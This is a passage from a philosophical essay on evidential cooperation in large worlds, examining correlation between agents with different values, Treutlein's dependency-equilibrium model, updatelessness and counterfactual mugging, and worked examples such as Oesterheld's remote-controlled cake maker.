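The ratio can be lower when the gains from trade are larger. In Oesterheld's example, the suffering reducer and the art lover can each provide the other with 100 times what they give up. If their positions are symmetric and their groups are equally large, cooperation is worthwhile as long as an agent's influence on those with other values is more than 1% of its influence on those who share its values. A critic of this trade therefore has to argue that the correlation between agents with different values is close to zero, while a critic of the paperclip deal only has to argue that agents correlate about two and a half times as strongly with those who share their values.

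The independence of the draws in Oesterheld's box also matters. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that if an agent had a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing no one, she would be betting her effort on an unlikely payoff. Uncertainty about premise 3 has this structure, because if the premise is true, it is true of all agents with other values. Suppose both sides give it a 90% chance of being true and believe that, if it is false, they influence everyone equally. Each side's expected influence on agents with other values is then a tenth of its influence on agents who share its values. They should still trade if each can provide more than ten times what it gives up, though they should expect that the trade will probably achieve nothing.

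Cooperation could backfire if agents with other values tended to choose the opposite of what one chooses oneself. Oesterheld finds this implausible because someone who learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated would normally raise her estimate of how many others cooperate. He adds that if cooperation is scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents (a measure of how far two choices vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero when n is large. However, the average would lie exactly on this lower bound if two equally large groups correlated perfectly within themselves and perfectly negatively with each other. The bound therefore allows the one pattern that would hurt ECL most, and only the argument about how people normally update counts against that pattern.

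Correlation in EDT depends on what an agent should believe, so no one could find the true ratios by surveying distant agents. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about which conditional probabilities are reasonable for someone who knows her own values. Buhler instead treats correlation as an objective fact about pairs of agents, but thinks the argument would have the same result either way. If correlation does depend on what agents should believe, two careful people with different starting probabilities could disagree about whether to cooperate without either having made a mistake.

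### Cooperation between agents who know their types

Treutlein's model builds self-knowledge in from the start. Each of n players has a type, t, and knows it. All players begin with the same prior probabilities over types, and each then updates on its own. The result is written p(t′|t), the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player's being of type t′. If α lists what each type does, the expected utility of a player of type t is

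EU_t(α) = u_t,t(α_t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u_t′,t(α_t′).

The first term is what the player achieves for its own values in its own region. The sum runs over all types, including t itself, and u_t′,t is what one player of type t′ achieves for the values of type t. With many players the sum dominates, so a player can practically ignore its own region.

If p(t|t) = 1, every other term in the sum is zero, so there is nobody to trade with. If it is below 1, trade is possible, but the gains can be small. For example, if two types are in symmetric positions, each may divide one unit of resources between its own values and the other's, with utility equal to the square root of the amount spent. The best even-handed compromise then raises each type's expected utility by about 41% if a player thinks the other type is as likely as its own. The gain falls to about 5% if p(t′|t) is a quarter, and to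 0.6% if it is a tenth. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic utility.

Treutlein also considers players who are unsure whether others are similar enough to them for ECL, and argues that these probabilities can include this uncertainty, though they seem to describe only which agents exist. For instance, one could treat art lovers who reason like the suffering reducer and art lovers who don't as separate types, with only the first type taking part in the compromise. The symmetry-breaking objection is then the claim that she should give a probability of zero to every type that takes part and has different values from hers. One can use the model to work out what would follow from that, but it takes the probabilities as given.

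The model also needs an account of rational choice that allows for correlation. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type does as well as it can given what the other types do and its beliefs about the other agents' types. When the benefits from different regions add up, each type therefore pursues only its own values. To allow for correlation, Treutlein adapts Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each action an agent takes has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it.

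Consider two players who can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if each believes that the other would defect if she did, because she then expects to gain $2 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. Mutual defection is also one if each believes that the other will defect whatever she does, because she then expects to lose $1 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. The game is the same in both cases, and only the players' beliefs about each other differ.

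Treutlein proves that any Pareto improvement on a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome that is better for some and worse for none, is a dependency equilibrium. So agents who know their own values and situations can hold mutually consistent beliefs that make cooperation the best choice for each of them. But the theorem doesn't show that agents ought to hold such beliefs. It assumes nothing about how similarly the types reason, so it applies even to types whose reasoning has nothing in common, and the suffering reducer can't conclude from it that the art lover would defect if she did.

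## Choosing as if one had not yet learned the facts

Premise 2 of the symmetry-breaking objection requires an agent to judge her options by everything she knows when she decides. Someone who accepts that self-knowledge destroys evidence can reject this premise instead of premise 3. Oesterheld recommends updatelessness, which implies that an agent should help other value systems now if she would have committed to helping them before she learned what sets her apart from their holders.

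### Committing before the news arrives

The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an extremely reliable predictor, will toss a coin. On tails, it will ask you for $100. On heads, it will give you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. The coin lands tails. Paying now costs you $100 and gains you nothing, so under EDT you should keep the money.

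Before the toss, however, you would have wanted to commit yourself to paying. The commitment is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while a commitment to refuse is worth nothing. Omega doesn't even have to be very reliable. If your commitment raises the probability of a favourable prediction by g, it is worth 5,000g − 50 dollars, which is positive whenever g is above 1%.

Oesterheld thinks you should commit as long as you don't know how the coin landed, even if it has already landed. Since nobody can foresee every such case, he suggests a single general commitment to respond to all future information in the way that looks best given what one knows now. An agent who has made this commitment still reacts to what she learns. If an apple tastes foul, she throws it away, because she would have planned to do that with a foul apple. She behaves differently from an ordinary evidentialist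 only in unusual cases, where how she would respond to one piece of news affects how well she does if the news is different.

Critics object that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most. The person who pays Omega gives up $100 knowing she will get nothing for it. Defenders reply that her policy does better on average, and that someone who couldn't stick to it would gladly have bought a device that forced her to. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether to assess single acts or whole policies. Premise 2 assumes that one should assess acts.

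The same policy restores cooperation in the two games where information had undermined it. In a donation ladder of 100 players, if everyone commits to cooperating before learning their number, each can expect $4.95 instead of $2, though player No. 1 will get nothing. In the postal-worker game, if all 20 players commit to answering C whatever anyone tells them, a forecast of defections can no longer cause them, and each player gets $38.

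A committed player still depends on her choice of policy being correlated with the others' choices. If the postal worker truthfully tells her that 18 players will defect, she has learned that most of them made no such commitment, and keeping hers costs her $5.

Causal decision theorists would make some of these commitments too. In another of Oesterheld's games, Omega announces that it will copy you tonight and that the copies will be your fellow players tomorrow. A causal decision theorist expects to defect tomorrow. Her copies will inherit any commitment she makes today, so she has reason to bind herself now to cooperate, by self-hypnosis if necessary. She has no such reason to commit to cooperating with agents who already exist in distant places, since nothing she does today can cause them to cooperate. Precommitment therefore doesn't lead her to ECL in general.

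### The remote-controlled cake maker

Information about the world can also change the terms on which agents are willing to cooperate. In another example of Oesterheld's, two agents will each receive a pair of buttons connected to a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one they know all this but not which flavour the machine makes. On day two they learn the flavour, and each presses one button. They can't communicate, but their reasoning about superrationality correlates perfectly.

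Suppose a unit of cake is worth 2 to an agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to the other agent, and the two kinds of machine are equally likely. If the machine makes vanilla and both agents serve themselves, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 2. If it makes strawberry, these values swap, so each agent gets 1.5 on average.

On day one the agents' positions mirror each other, so they would naturally adopt a compromise utility function that gives their utilities equal weight. Suppose they keep to it after learning that the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 can produce 1 unit of utility by serving herself or 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 by serving agent 2, so she gives her cake away. Agent 2 can produce 2 by serving herself or 1.2 by serving agent 1, so she keeps hers. Agent 2 ends up with 2.2 units of vanilla, worth 4.4 to her, and agent 1 gets nothing. Over the two possible machines, each agent's average utility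 is 2.2.

On day two, agent 1 can see that this compromise gives her nothing. Oesterheld suggests that agents who chose their weights only now might count agent 1's utility double. A unit of vanilla would then count equally whoever received it, so each agent would press the button that sends more cake, which benefits the other agent. Agent 1 would get 1.2 and agent 2 would get 2.4, for an average of 1.8 over both machines.

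| Policy | Agent 1, strawberry machine | Agent 1, vanilla machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves herself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset on day two | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights kept from day one | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Agent 2's results are the same with the machines swapped, so on day one both agents want to commit to keeping the equal weights. But one of them will then get 0 when she could have had 1 by ignoring the compromise, and she will know this when she presses the button.

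Oesterheld doubts that the weights in ECL would shift much in practice once agents had taken a few basic factors into account. To know that a compromise is bad for your values overall, you would need broad and reliable knowledge of what agents throughout the multiverse can do, and a loss in your own universe is little evidence of that. He gives one extreme case in which the temptation to stop compromising would be strong. Suppose there is some obscure way to reprogram large parts of the multiverse, and using it depletes a shared resource. A civilization that found it would suddenly have far more power than its partners. He advises persuading superrational agents to become updateless before they come across such information.

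### Disregarding one's own values

The cake maker example doesn't answer the symmetry-breaking objection. Both agents know their tastes from the start, and on day two they disregard only the flavour. Oesterheld also stipulates that their decisions correlate perfectly despite their different tastes, which assumes that premise 3 is false. Learning the flavour doesn't break the correlation either, since agents who reset their weights still cooperate, and updatelessness only gets the agents better terms.

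When an updateless agent ranks policies, it disregards some of what it has learned about the world, but it normally keeps its utility function. If a suffering reducer and an art lover both disregarded everything they knew about their resources and surroundings, the first would still look for the policy that reduces suffering most, and the second for the one that does most for art. A critic can therefore say that the suffering reducer's choice of policy is evidence only about other suffering reducers. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, the same would presumably apply to their choices of policy.

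She could go further and treat her values as one more fact she has learned, while still holding them. Suppose she became a suffering reducer through an accident of upbringing and was equally likely to have become an art lover. She can now give up 1 unit of suffering reduction to produce 3 units of art, and as an art lover she could have given up 1 unit of art to produce 3 units of suffering reduction. Judged by her present values, a policy of helping the other side loses 1 unit in the actual case and gains 3 in the other, an average gain of 1 unit.

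This calculation assumes that her art-loving counterpart follows the same policy. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction connects what you do on tails with what you receive on heads. Here the only connection is that people with different values might reason alike, and premise 3 denies that this would make her choice evidence about her counterpart's. If her choice is such evidence, she hardly needs updatelessness, because a large universe probably already contains art lovers who reason as she does, and she can cooperate with them on ordinary evidential grounds.

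The connection would be secure if both agents chose before knowing which values were theirs, because they would then face the same problem with the same information. They would be choosing from an original position, in which one does not yet know which agent one will be, or with what values and resources. The economist John Harsanyi used this idea to argue for giving everyone's utility equal weight. Oesterheld uses it similarly when he discusses how a compromise should weight its members. He says updatelessness makes Harsanyi's argument more appealing because it "asks us to make our decisions from a similar perspective". He does not use the original position to show that agents with different values correlate.

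It is also unclear what someone in the original position should maximise. If she is equally likely to be any of n agents, the obvious candidate is the average of their utilities, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, but this depends on the scale of each utility function, and utility has no natural unit. Oesterheld points out that 4s + v and 400s + 100v describe the same taste for strawberry and vanilla cake, yet an agent with the second function counts a hundred times as much in the sum. She must decide how to compare utilities between agents before she can choose any policy. This problem is easy to overlook in the cake maker example because the two agents' tastes mirror each other.

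Oesterheld applies the original position only in part. He objects to some equal weightings because a millionaire would have to spend half her resources on a beggar's preferences and would get little in return. He prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. But the millionaire can complain only because she knows that she is rich, which she would not know in the original position.

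### Reasons for being updateless about what one already knows

Even if someone could describe the original position exactly, an agent would still need a reason to choose from it. Oesterheld's main argument is that anyone who understood the issue would commit in advance to being updateless. That argument applies to information an agent has not yet received, but people who come across ECL already know roughly what they value. The suffering reducer could not have made the commitment before she had any values.

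People who are undecided about ethics are a partial exception, because they don't yet know what they will come to value. They could commit to a compromise now and keep to it whatever they later conclude. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* mentions encouraging such people to follow the multiverse-wide compromise instead of spending time on ethical deliberation. But most people who worry about the objection have already made up their minds about ethics.

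Oesterheld also says that if you had reasoned correctly about decision theory all along, you would pay in counterfactual mugging without ever having made a commitment. This claim is stronger because it implies that people should honour commitments they should have made but didn't. In support, he cites justifications that do not depend on precommitment, including proposals by Ryan Carey, Stuart Armstrong and Gary Drescher, and one by Fallenstein that appeals to "logical zombies", minds that are mathematically possible but never physically run. He calls these justifications more complicated and not well established, and his argument does not depend on them.

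He adds that uncertainty about who you are can sometimes produce updateless behaviour without any special principle. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating you. When you see tails, you may be the real person or a simulation that Omega is running after the coin landed heads. If these are equally likely, and the simulation cares about the real person's money, paying is also worth $4,950 under ordinary EDT. But this wouldn't make a suffering reducer uncertain about her values, because an accurate simulation of her would be a suffering reducer too.

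### Whether a true original position exists

In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor illustrates updateless compromise with two brothers who share a pizza. Half each would normally be fair, but one brother likes pizza more and happens to be hungrier tonight. If they had agreed on a rule long ago, before knowing which of them this would be, both would have expected to do better by giving the hungrier brother more. The less hungry brother, if he is updateless, therefore accepts the smaller share. This example is closer to ignorance of one's own values than the cake maker example, because the facts the brothers disregard include which of them likes pizza more. But both brothers want pizza, and growing up together gave them many chances to agree on a rule, which the suffering reducer and the distant art lover never had.

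Gloor finds the arguments for updatelessness intriguing but is sceptical about applying them to ECL, and warns that this discussion is probably confused in parts. People may be psychologically unable to keep to such a compromise once they learn they are on the losing side. Gloor also doubts that a true original position exists. Even someone who has thought little about other value systems will have a rough idea of whether her own would benefit from an updateless compromise. If she commits because she expects to be among the winners, she can't infer that agents who expect to lose will also commit.

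The cake maker example shows roughly how much foreknowledge would spoil a deal. Suppose both agents believe on day one that the machine makes vanilla with probability p. Agent 1 then expects 4.4 × (1 − p) if they keep equal weights and 2.4 − 1.2p if they reset them on day two. She prefers equal weights as long as p is below 0.625, and agent 2 prefers them as long as p is above 0.375. Between those limits, both agents can commit for the same reason, even with a slight hunch about who will win, because each expects more from keeping the weights than from resetting them. Outside the limits, the likely loser would rather reset the weights. Gloor's point applies there, and also inside the limits to any agent who commits only because the odds favour her.

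*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* takes a more favourable view of updatelessness, which it says "arguably increases the game-theoretic symmetry" of many interactions and so makes it easier for evidentialists to cooperate. That is plausible for differences in power, position or information. For example, a strong civilization and a weak one face much the same decision if each disregards what it has learned about its own strength. But a suffering reducer and an art lover who disregard the same facts still want different things.

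Chi describes a possible use of updatelessness in reply to a comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. Some civilizations will succeed in giving advanced AI systems the values they intend, and others will fail. Those that succeed could use some of their resources to promote the values of those that fail. Chi is unsure whether people would have to commit to this before they knew which group they were in, or whether an updateless civilization could adopt the policy after succeeding, reasoning that it had been the right one all along.

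### How much to disregard

An updateless agent must also decide how far back to go. Gloor mentions two possibilities. She could go back to the moment when she first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of updatelessness, or to a "logical prior", a starting point from which even the facts of logic are uncertain. At the first point, she would already know her values and much about her strategic position. A logical prior might exclude that knowledge, but Gloor admits to not understanding what it would involve, and no actual person has ever been in that position. Two agents who go back to different points, or start from different probabilities, may also choose different policies, which would break the symmetry again.

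Going further back also has a drawback, because an agent who fixes her policy early relies on whatever mistaken beliefs she had at the time. In counterfactual mugging, it is obvious which fact to disregard because the rules specify a fair coin and a payment for each side. Outside such puzzles, information that weakens cooperation in one situation may be essential for acting well in another, and an agent often cannot tell which it will be until she has learned it. A rule to disregard whatever would harm cooperation doesn't help her much if she has to examine the information to apply it.

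Updatelessness also does not determine which bargain agents should strike. Suppose two agents can divide $10 only if their demands total $10 or less. One guesses that most people are accommodating and commits to demanding $7 whatever she learns about the other. If the other does the same, both get nothing. An agent willing to respond to what she learned could have settled for $3 after seeing the other's demand. Ignoring information about the other players preserved cooperation in the postal-worker game, but here it prevents a deal.

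Distant agents in ECL can't observe each other's demands, so they can't adjust their own to resolve a conflict and have to arrive at compatible terms independently. Committing early doesn't ensure that they will, since an agent who commits to terms that favour her own values has reason to expect others to commit to terms that favour theirs.
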